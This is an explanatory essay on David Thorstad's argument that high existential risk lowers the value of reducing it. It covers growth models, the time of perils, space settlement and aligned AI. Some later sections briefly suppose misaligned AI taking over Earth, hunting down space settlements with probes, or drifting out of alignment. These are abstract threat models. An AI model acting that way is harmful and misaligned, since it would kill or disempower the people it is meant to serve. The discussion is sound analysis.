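# Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" and the value of reducing existential risk

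## The argument and its basic model

In *High risk, low reward*, published in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the value of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He argues that, contrary to what most people would expect, reducing this risk now tends to be less valuable the higher the risk humanity faces century after century.

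Thorstad challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, so much that work on poverty or global health can hardly compare. The idea goes back to Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse because it also prevents the lives of everyone who might have come later. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this should matter for action now because an existential catastrophe could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people acting together could prevent it. So an act that targets a near-future event can have an expected value (the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability) that grows with the size of humanity's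 potential. This reasoning is central to longtermism, the view that the best things we can do now are best mainly because of their effects on the far future.

Many people who accept the thesis also accept existential risk pessimism, the view that existential risk this century is very high. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. Thorstad uses 20% in his examples.

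The two claims seem to support each other, since a probable danger usually deserves more attention than an improbable one. In public debate, advocates of work to reduce existential risk have stressed that the risk is high, and doubters have replied that it is low. Thorstad suggests in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post that shares the article's title, that each side's argument may have supported the other's conclusion.

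### Where the argument came from

The underlying model comes from Ord (2014), who described it in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. On this simple model, the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and Ord used it to find what further assumptions would make the value vast. A shortened version became an appendix to Ord's book *The Precipice* in 2020. *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), by Tom Adamczewski, who also wrote under the name Thomas Sittler, is still the fullest account of why the model behaves as it does.

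In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad (2022) credited the model to both Ord and Adamczewski and used it to argue against the pessimists. Adamczewski declined the joint credit, and the 2023 article credits only Ord.

Thorstad's challenge is distinctive because he concedes so much. He wants an argument that could persuade a convinced pessimist, so he grants that we should judge actions by their expected value. He also grants total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so that extra happy lives in the distant future count in full. Other critics dispute one or the other. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts the longtermist's values but argues for a decision rule that gives more weight to worse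 outcomes. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on such risk aversion, or on discounting people's well-being because they live in the future. He regards those objections as possible additions to his own.

### The Simple Model

The model rests on three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, which is the chance of existential catastrophe in that century given survival up to its start. Every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The second assumption goes well beyond the estimates from Ord and the Oxford conference, which concern only this century.

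A century counts towards the total only if humanity gets through it. The present century therefore contributes v(1 − r), the next one v(1 − r)², the one after that v(1 − r)³, and so on without end. There is a quick way to add all this up. Call the total V. With probability 1 − r humanity survives the century, gains v, and then stands exactly where it stood before, with a future worth V ahead of it. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives

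V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours. At 0.2%, it is worth 499v.

Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later centuries as they were. It adds fr to the chance of surviving the century. Survival brings the century itself plus the future beyond it, v + V, and that sum is v/r. The action is therefore worth

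fr × v/r = fv.

The value of a given proportional cut in risk does not depend on the level of risk. At r = 20%, a 10% cut lowers the risk to 18%. This adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.1v. At r = 0.2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk to 0.18%. This adds only 0.02 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is now worth 500v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. When risk is higher, the cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the future is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

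So pessimism is irrelevant on this model, and eliminating this century's risk altogether, the most anyone can achieve, is worth one century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, values a year of the present world at roughly 8 billion people with 0.85 healthy life-years each, which makes a century worth 680 billion healthy life-years. Cutting the risk by one part in a hundred would then be worth 6.8 billion healthy life-years, an enormous amount of good by any ordinary standard. But cutting it by one part in a trillion, an example Thorstad uses, would be worth about eight months of one healthy life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more. Whether existential risk work does more good than the alternatives therefore depends on what a given effort achieves and costs, and is no longer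 settled in advance by the size of the future.

Much informal reasoning about extinction skips this step. Sittler, following Ord, describes a "trivial model" in which the future is worth (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of never getting there. If A is immense, even a tiny reduction in R is worth more than anything else. But people can't act on R directly, only on this century's risk, and it is easy to treat the two as the same number. They are very different if risk persists. At 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty.

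### Relative and absolute cuts

An obvious objection is that the comparison is unfair to the pessimist, because halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points while halving a 2% risk removes one. Perhaps we should instead compare cuts of equal absolute size, such as from 20% to 19% and from 2% to 1%.

Measuring the reduction in absolute terms makes things worse for the pessimist. Let f now be the amount that the action subtracts from this century's risk. The action then adds f to the chance of survival, and survival is still worth v/r, so the action is worth fv/r. A cut from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while a cut from 2% to 1% is worth ten times as much, because the future it protects is expected to last ten times as long. The value still cannot exceed v, since no action can subtract more risk than there is.

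Which measure is fairer depends on how hard risk is to remove. Ord and Sittler prefer the relative measure because a percentage point of risk should be much harder to eliminate when few remain, and Muñoz Morán keeps it for the same reason. If high risks are high partly because nobody has tried the easy remedies, the same money may buy a larger f in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and pessimism would then raise the value of the work. But any given f would still be worth no more than one century.

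### If later centuries are worth more

Most people who care about the long term would find the assumption that every century has the same value plainly false, because future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better. Thorstad therefore lets value grow, first linearly, so that the second century is worth 2v and the third 3v, and then quadratically, so that they are worth 4v and 9v.

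The action still adds fr to the chance of survival, and only the value of survival changes. Under linear growth, survival is worth v/r², so the action is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, survival is worth v(2 − r)/r³, so the action is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk in both cases, along with constant value for comparison and cubic growth, which Thorstad treats in an appendix.

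| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk for everyone, but far more for the optimist, because the most valuable centuries are ones that a pessimist hardly expects humanity to reach. With quadratic growth, that value is 4.5v for someone who puts the risk at 20% and 49,950v for someone who puts it at 0.2%. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the article for the Global Priorities Institute describes this as a race between accumulating risk and accumulating improvement. At r = 20% with quadratic growth, the expected contribution of each century rises until about the ninth, which is worth 81v if humanity reaches its end and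 about 11v after accounting for the chance that it doesn't. The fiftieth century would be worth 2,500v, but its expected contribution is less than a twentieth of v.

Cubic growth is the case with a physical rationale, since a civilisation that spread from Earth in every direction at constant speed would fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that this is a good guide to the coming centuries. Demographic models project a shrinking population, a civilisation would have to be single-minded to keep expanding in all directions, and the expansion would have to start soon to matter much at high risk. Even setting these doubts aside, cubic growth gives a value of 60.5v at 20% risk, which is large but still some way short of astronomical.

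### Cutting the risk of every century

The pessimist can also dispute the assumption that we affect only our own century. Sittler reports Ord's examples of work that might last: experience with nuclear arms control could carry over to later weapons, and stable institutions could deal with new risks.

If the effects last for a limited time, the gain is limited too. Abolishing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N times v, on constant value. So take the most generous case, in which one action today cuts the risk of every century, forever, by the fraction f. The future was worth v(1 − r)/r, which is the same as v/r − v. Replacing r by (1 − f)r turns it into v/((1 − f)r) − v, and the difference between the two is

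f/(1 − f) × v/r.

As f approaches 1, this grows without limit, so a complete and permanent end to existential risk would have infinite value. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve it. Short of that, the values are surprisingly modest. At r = 20%, a 10% cut in the risk of all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45v. The second figure is this low because a 90% cut still leaves a 2% risk in every century, so civilisation can expect about 49 more centuries instead of four. Pessimism about the starting risk lowers the value just as much here as before. If the risk starts at 0.2%, the same 90% cut is worth 4,500v.

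Muñoz Morán covers the cases between one century and forever, using years as the unit. With constant value and a yearly risk that compounds to 20% per century, an action that lowers the risk by one part in ten thousand is worth 0.0047 years of present value if its effect lasts for 50 years, 0.030 if it lasts for 500 and 0.044 if it lasts for 2,000. A permanent effect would be worth only slightly more, because humanity is unlikely to survive beyond 2,000 years at that risk. Muñoz Morán suspects that few real interventions would have effects lasting longer than 50 years.

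The pessimist's position could be saved if existential risk fell to a very low level and stayed there, whatever the cause. Thorstad thinks this is the most promising repair. He calls it the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low if humanity survives.

### How much could a century be worth?

There is one kind of growth that overturns these results without any fall in risk. Suppose the value of a century grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each time. At r = 20%, growth of 25% per century is enough to break the model. Each century is then worth 1.25 times the one before and humanity is 0.8 times as likely to reach its end, and since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the expected contributions never shrink and the sum has no limit. Growth of 25% per century is only about 0.22% a year. Just under the threshold the answers are small again: a 10%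 cut is worth 0.6v at 20% growth per century and 3.1v at 24%. (Thorstad's appendix calls these growth rates annual, but his formula applies them per century.)

Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible. Growth has been exponential for only a few recent centuries, after millions of years of slower change, and he says no economist projects that it will continue forever. If output per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. More wealth also doesn't bring proportionately more well-being. Thorstad sees no reason to think that Elon Musk, who is over a million times richer than he is, has a million times his well-being. Population growth could still make total well-being rise in step with wealth, but most economists think that rising output no longer drives population growth. Sittler adds that physics rules out endless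 exponential growth and allows cubic growth at most.

These are good reasons to doubt endless growth, and without it the value is no longer infinite, but they are weaker reasons to doubt fast growth that eventually stops. If the value of a century doubled thirty times, it would reach about a billion times today's level, and the growth phase alone would make a 10% cut in risk at r = 20% worth about 89,000v.

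One critic of the 2022 version argued that a mature civilisation would not grow quadratically for ever. The critic expected it to expand very quickly, reach the limits of the available resources and level off. Even a cautious guess based on a share of the Sun's energy, the critic said, makes each of its centuries worth more than a billion of ours. Thorstad agreed that constant value would be a bad assumption and said that he had included the growth models for that reason. He pointed out that at 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth only about 1,085v even if value grows with the fourth power of time, and about 24,000v with the fifth power, so it takes a great deal of growth to match the effect of slightly more optimism about risk. He had not worked through a curve that rises and levels off, and he invited the critic to try. He also gave the more general answer that an astronomically valuable future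 may count for little if humanity is unlikely enough to survive to reach it.

That answer is right in principle, but how much it helps depends on when the plateau begins. Suppose each century is worth v for the next T centuries and Gv after that. The later period then adds fGv(1 − r)^T to the value of the action. With G at a billion, r at 20% and a 10% cut, this is about 11 million v if the plateau begins after ten centuries, 124,000v after thirty, 1,400v after fifty and almost nothing after a hundred. Muñoz Morán modelled a levelling curve and found something similar. With risk held at 20% per century, the cut of one part in ten thousand that lasts for 50 years is worth about 1,800 years of present value, compared with 0.0047 years when value stays constant.

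Half of Thorstad's claim still holds. In these models, pessimism never increases the value of reducing existential risk, and it lowers that value more the longer the plateau takes to arrive. The other half, that high and lasting risk defeats the astronomical value thesis, holds only for someone who thinks that a civilisation producing a billion times as much value per century as ours is either impossible or many thousands of years away. A total utilitarian who expects rapid settlement of space has no reason to believe either.

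## Falling risk, and whether wisdom, wealth or space settlement could bring it

In Thorstad's model of the time of perils, humanity faces N dangerous centuries with risk r in each, and if it survives them, every later century carries a much lower risk, r_l. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets discover how to destroy themselves, and that some set limits in time to survive while others perish.

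Each century is again worth v. A future spent entirely at the lower risk would be worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l,

which is the Simple Model's formula with r_l in place of r. It comes to 999v at a post-peril risk of 0.1% per century and 9,999v at 0.01%.

As before, cutting this century's risk by the fraction f adds fr to the chance of surviving it. Survival brings the present century plus whatever humanity can expect from the rest of the dangerous period, together worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. It also brings a chance of reaching safety, which is (1 − r)^(N−1) because N − 1 dangerous centuries still lie ahead. The cut is therefore worth

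fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The first term is at most fv, the value of the same cut in the Simple Model, so any astronomical value has to come from the second term. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries with r = 20%, and we cut this century's risk by 10%. The cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. If safety means a risk of 0.1% per century, reaching it is worth 999v, and the increase is worth 1.6% of that, or about 16v. The table gives the value of the same cut in other cases.

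| Post-peril risk | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of the online draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a two-century period and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the draft's own table and formula give 16.)

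Thorstad illustrates why the dangerous period must be short with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long and happy life after that. That person should spend a lot on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasted for a year instead, the chance of surviving would be less than one in 10^35 whatever the person did today, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

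If the dangerous period is short, a higher present risk makes reducing that risk more valuable, as pessimists expected. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the present risk is 2% and 16v if it is 20%. With fifty dangerous centuries, the same increase in risk lowers the value from 0.8v to 0.1v. Even 160v is hardly astronomical, but safe centuries may be worth far more than ours, and any increase in their value multiplies the second term.

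### Must some risk always remain?

A constant risk, however small, makes extinction practically certain eventually. The critic who expected value to level off also thought that this made the model misleading. A post-peril risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. The critic found that absurd for a civilisation that is trying to survive, since engineers routinely reduce the failure rates of aircraft and rockets by enormous factors. Thorstad replied that a lasting chance of survival requires risk to keep falling fast enough indefinitely, and that someone has to explain why it would.

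*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), an economic model discussed below, gives the exact condition for a nonzero chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If X is the sum of the risk at every moment from now on, that chance is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. Risk that falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is time, falls fast enough to keep X finite, but risk that falls in proportion to 1/t does not. Thorstad had asked for exponential decline, which is faster than necessary.

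The critic is right that a fixed r_l caps the value of the future. But at a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity can still expect to survive about a million more years. Pointing out that risk might fall further doesn't help someone who has no reason to expect risk even that low.

Muñoz Morán's model for Rethink Priorities doesn't assume constant risk, and lets both risk and value follow any path from year to year. In one worked example, the yearly risk compounds to 20% over the first hundred years, then falls to 0.01% a year, or roughly 1% per century. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the present world in this example, compared with about 2.5 years if the risk never fell.

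The size of this effect depends heavily on how value grows. If value is constant, the cut of one part in ten thousand that lasts for 50 years is worth 0.0047 years under constant risk and 0.088 years in Muñoz Morán's time of perils. With cubic growth, its worth rises from 3.4 years to 546,000. Adding a second dangerous period later removes only about a fifth of the value. A gradual decline in risk raises the value of the cut much less than a sharp drop does. The cut is then worth about 5% more than under constant risk if value stays constant, and about 65% more with cubic growth. In all these cases the value stays finite as long as risk settles above zero.

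So pessimists need a reason to expect risk to fall steeply. Such a reason is hard to find, since they usually think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and later technologies will presumably be even more powerful. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a fall anyway, but leaves out the possibility that advanced AI would cause it.

### Wisdom and unity

Sagan thought the trouble was that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord agrees. He describes humanity as a collective agent still in its infancy that could acquire civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A society can become more patient even if its average member doesn't, for example by setting up better institutions.

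Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail why such growth should come soon or how it would reduce risk so drastically. He accepts that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made some governments more patient, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad estimates how much uniting the world's countries could reduce existential risk. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5%. If all countries merged into a single actor, it would represent at most twenty times as many people, so it would give existential risk at most twenty times as much importance. Suppose the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1%. The top row of the table shows how little this achieves, even if the dangerous period lasts only two centuries.

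This estimate covers only one effect of unity, that a government would take more people's safety into account. But states build nuclear and biological weapons largely because they fear each other, so a united world would have less reason to build them, and that effect could be larger than a factor of twenty.

Jebari and Adler (2025) develop that thought in the best reply to Thorstad on this point, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper of the Institute for Futures Studies. They argue that humanity will probably unite under a world system of governance if it doesn't die out first. By this they mean a global set of institutions and norms that can settle disputes and reduce the competition for security between great powers, which need not amount to a world state. They base this prediction on the main theories of international relations: realism, which explains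 politics by the struggle for power and security; liberalism, which stresses trade and institutions; and constructivism, which stresses shared norms and identities. They argue that such a system would significantly reduce extinction risk, including risk from emerging technologies and from natural causes.

That is a mechanism of the kind Thorstad asked for, but it would have to work quickly. If unification took twenty centuries at 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving to see it. Getting from 20% per century to 0.1% would also take a two-hundredfold reduction, and a significant reduction might not be that large. A world system could also become a permanent global tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe in the broader sense of the term.

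### Wealth

Some economists think that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once it is rich. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2019 draft that existential risk could follow the same curve, and that we may now have the technology to destroy ourselves but not yet be rich enough to spend much on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

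Aschenbrenner's economy has one sector that produces consumption, C, and another that produces safety, H. Risk at time t is

δ_t = δ̄ × C_t^ε × H_t^(−β),

where δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises risk by about ε per cent, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β per cent. As people grow richer, the best policy moves workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions it does so fast enough to drive risk towards zero and leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy raises risk strongly and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

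Thorstad objects, first, that consumption drives climate risk but not the risks that worry pessimists most. Engineered pandemics and misaligned AI come from advances in technology, which the model treats separately as an input to both sectors, so its results about consumption may not apply to technology. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous. Only deflection technology would fully protect against an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, yet Ord and other pessimists advise against developing it because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards Earth. Third, the model describes the best allocation of resources, but real societies fall well short of that because safety is a global public good, and each country would rather let others pay for it.

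The 2024 version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, meets the first objection directly. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of it that they actually consume, after giving up the rest for safety. Risk is now

δ_t = δ̄ × A_t^α × x_t^β.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They say they believe the model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft.

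At first, the best policy gives up no consumption for safety, and risk rises with technology. Later, it gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and risk falls. Humanity has a chance of avoiding man-made catastrophe forever if two conditions hold. First, β must exceed α, which means that risk would fall if people kept consumption at its present level and put every further gain into safety. Second, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, must exceed 1. There is then a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone, and extra safety eventually becomes worth more than extra consumption. The authors set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

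In their simulation, the risk today is about 0.1% a year. It peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, with a 65% chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe. At the long-run rate their settings imply, risk takes about 170 years to halve and would take more than a thousand years to reach 0.1% per century. This decline is much slower than Thorstad's sudden drop, but it would still support the pessimist's case for reducing risk. A 10% cut in this century's risk would add about one percentage point to the 65%. If the only remaining danger were natural catastrophe, which they put below one in 870,000 a year, that increase would be worth roughly 90v, even if no later century were better than ours. But the 65% is an illustration, since they chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see.

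The second objection now depends on whether β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it does. If it doesn't, the only way to escape catastrophe in their model is to let consumption fall to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation. Thorstad's asteroid example doesn't show that the assumption is false, since a society can also reduce risk by banning or restricting a technology, and their x covers such measures. Still, he gives a reason to doubt that money can always buy safety.

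The third objection still holds, though in a weaker form. The planner in the simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, so risk can fall without unusual concern for distant generations. But someone has to weigh the costs and benefits for the whole world and act on the result, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason to expect bad policy. In its model, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to have descendants who will enjoy the benefits of long-term investment, and this weakens their incentive to reduce the risk. The model applies Thorstad's reasoning about the value of the future to what societies will actually do, and it suggests that safety spending may come late where risk is highest.

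Thorstad suggests that slowing technological growth may be a large part of reducing risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping at today's level would mean living with today's dangers until one of them killed us. In their simulation, a sudden jump ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Their argument holds when the danger comes from having a technology. When it comes from developing one, complete stagnation is safest, and faster growth could raise or lower the risk. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

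### Space settlement

Sagan believed that a civilisation must settle space to survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. The statistical argument is that if ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of perishing in a given century, the chance of all ten perishing in that century would be only about one in ten million.

The case for space settlement assumes that disasters strike each settlement independently. If half of the danger came from something that could kill people everywhere at once, about 10% per century would remain however many settlements there were. Thorstad accepts that natural disasters are largely independent, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, out of a total of one in six. Settlement might also help with climate change,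 which Ord puts at one in a thousand. That leaves engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that an AI system that had taken over the whole Earth would fail to overcome a few colonists on Mars.

Distance might protect people once they had spread over many light years, because they would have years to prepare for a threat from another star. Thorstad thinks settlement on that scale is many millennia away. If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

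Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that not every settlement would have to be safe. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact. War with them would be slow and mostly pointless. Dangerous information, including misaligned AI, can travel at the speed of light, but someone has to receive it. Rendall expects some settlements to find ways of keeping it out, and if there were enough settlements, a surviving minority could have a very long future.

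A commenter called titotal answered that an AI system trying to kill everyone wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send a probe. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlements on other planets would also be easier to destroy than cities on Earth. Rendall replied that even ten settlements within the solar system might include some that isolated themselves, that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt them down, and that great distances usually favour the defender. But as titotal pointed out, the question of motive arises on Earth too. An AI system might have no reason to kill the people of a remote island, and if it had one, such as a use for every available resource, the same reason would apply to a colony on Pluto.

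Rendall's argument works best for dangers that spread by contact, such as pandemics, and for settlements that could survive without supplies from Earth. Another commenter doubted that a settlement could do so without technology at least as advanced as ours, which counts against Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology. The survivors would also have to be numerous, or become so. A settlement with a thousandth of the present population, lasting ten thousand centuries, would be worth only 10v under the basic model's assumptions. Rendall mainly suggests that a settlement could resist a hostile superintelligence with a superintelligence of its own. But if people could build one that reliably protected them on Mars, they could presumably have built it on Earth.

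## Whether advanced AI would end the dangerous period

Thorstad's survey of reasons to expect safety leaves out advanced AI, the reason many pessimists rely on most. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* mentions that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. The paper does not pursue the idea because it depends on too many conceptual and empirical questions to address in one paper. When readers of the 2022 version raised the point, Thorstad replied that a discussion of AI would have little to do with his models and that the debates about it would take much longer to settle. He agreed that the AI argument matters more if the other arguments fail.

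The gap is large because pessimists tend to treat AI as both a major danger and the main reason to expect safety later. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10% over the next hundred years, more than all other dangers combined. But as one reader told Thorstad, an AI system able to wipe out people on several planets would presumably also be able, if aligned, to protect them, so the same assumption about AI's power supports both views.

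### How aligned AI could keep risk low

The best-known statement of the positive case is a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman from September 2022. Shulman was answering *The discount rate is not zero* (2022), a post which argued that new threats will keep appearing and old ones will linger. It assumed a long-run risk of one in 10,000 per year, which gives humanity about 8,200 more years on average. Shulman thought it quite likely that the risk would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry lists the seven reasons:

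- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
- Local production will make supply chains short and easy to rebuild.
- Space settlement will protect against local disruption.
- Aligned AI will block misaligned AI and many other threats.
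- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, and the world will probably end up in some stable situation.

The first five deal with particular dangers and offer little protection against a new one. The last two are more general, and Shulman explains how they would work in his replies to a sceptical reader. A misaligned AI system could grow explosively today because so many resources are unclaimed. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every living person. Once aligned systems had used up that room, a rogue system would have nowhere to grow, and it would face an enormous AI police force. States could also agree to give up war with weapons of mass destruction and have AI systems that they had all built or inspected together enforce the treaty. Shulman thinks such systems could enforce the ban for billions of years.

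No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years, so this step needs its own defence. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman offer one in *AGI and Lock-In*, a report on how artificial general intelligence could lock in the course of the future. They argue that AI would make it feasible to preserve a set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors see things differently, but software can be copied without error and the copies can be checked against each other.

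Shulman put the chance of reaching a robust state at more than 50%, and the risk remaining in it at around one in a million per century, roughly the chance of meeting an alien civilisation. If there are two dangerous centuries at 20% risk, as in the earlier examples, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v if Shulman's robust state is certain to follow, and 8,000v if it has a 50% chance of following. The sceptical reader thought that misaligned AI in the hands of bad actors might alone leave a risk of 1–5% per century. If the remaining risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth only 1.6v. AI would therefore have to do more than make the world much safer for the cut to be worth thousands of v. Permanently halving the risk from 20% to 10% per century would be a great achievement, but it would raise the expected value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

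### A danger that comes once

Thorstad's basic model assumes that humanity faces the same risk every century. In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, doesn't fit that assumption. Nuclear war is a "state risk", which adds up for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Superintelligence is better seen as a "transition risk", a term Rendall takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, because it may kill everyone when it arrives, but the danger may not return if humanity survives.

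Rendall also argues that if superintelligence is impossible, it is impossible in every century, so the uncertainty about whether it is possible is settled only once, in what the economist Talbot Page called a single "trial". Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is possible, and that if it is, it brings a 20% risk of extinction every century. The risk this century is then 10%. Applying that 10% to every century would give humanity a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty centuries. The actual chance in this example is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is impossible and never poses a risk.

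This is a good objection to extrapolating from one century's risk, but it does little to raise the value of AI safety work. If superintelligence is impossible, there is no AI catastrophe to prevent. If it is possible, the risk in the example is still 20% every century, and the future that AI safety work protects is as short as Thorstad says. The objection raises the value of preventing pandemics more, since that work may protect a world in which AI was never a threat.

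On its own, the transition argument only slightly strengthens the case for AI safety work. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk, as Ord estimates, and all other dangers add 7% per century forever. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth this century is worth about 0.06v if that risk recurs every century, and about 0.13v if it comes only once. The value roughly doubles but remains tiny because the other dangers would still end civilisation after about fourteen centuries on average. For the pessimist to justify a much higher value, AI would have to remove those dangers too.

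Rendall accepts this, and suggests that a benign "singleton", a superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors, might end the dangerous period. Rendall sees a 5 or 10% chance that a singleton, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. Asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgement and was more confident that 0.5% was too low than that 10% was high enough.

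It is also unclear whether AI will be a transition risk. One commenter objected that the arrival of nuclear weapons was a transition too, yet the danger remained. *The discount rate is not zero* similarly argues that AI might be aligned at first and become misaligned later, so people would have to guard it indefinitely, much as they guard nuclear weapons. Anyone who calls AI a transition risk still has to show why the danger would end, as Shulman tries to do.

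Two more of Rendall's objections don't depend on AI. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%, the average of almost zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower. Rendall also points out that many catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation might still be followed by a very long human future. Thorstad's models leave out this possibility.

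### How aligned AI could fail to bring safety

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, breaks the AI version of the time of perils hypothesis into 18 premises. Five concern the step from aligned AI to lasting safety. Aligned AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, must stop misaligned AI, and must stay aligned indefinitely. It must also never fall under a bad actor's control or be defeated by an unknown danger.

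Any of these could fail. AI might make the world richer without making it safer, or advance bioengineering faster than anyone learns to control it. Developers might have to give up some of a system's capability to keep it aligned, and then find it too weak to protect anyone. Defence against engineered pathogens might require more surveillance than people would accept. Great-power war could become harder to prevent if AI speeds up arms races.

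Bernard doubts that even advanced AI could prevent supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts, but if only natural risk remained, the 10% cut would still be worth 160v on Ord's estimate of that risk, in the example with two dangerous centuries. Misuse is a more serious problem. An aligned AI system does what its developers or users intend, so it is only as safe as the people who direct it. Bernard mentions terrorists and people who would use AI to increase their own share of wealth. A dictator could also use the means of making good policies permanent, and just as effectively. Shulman expects the world to settle into some stable situation, but this doesn't imply that the situation will be a good one.

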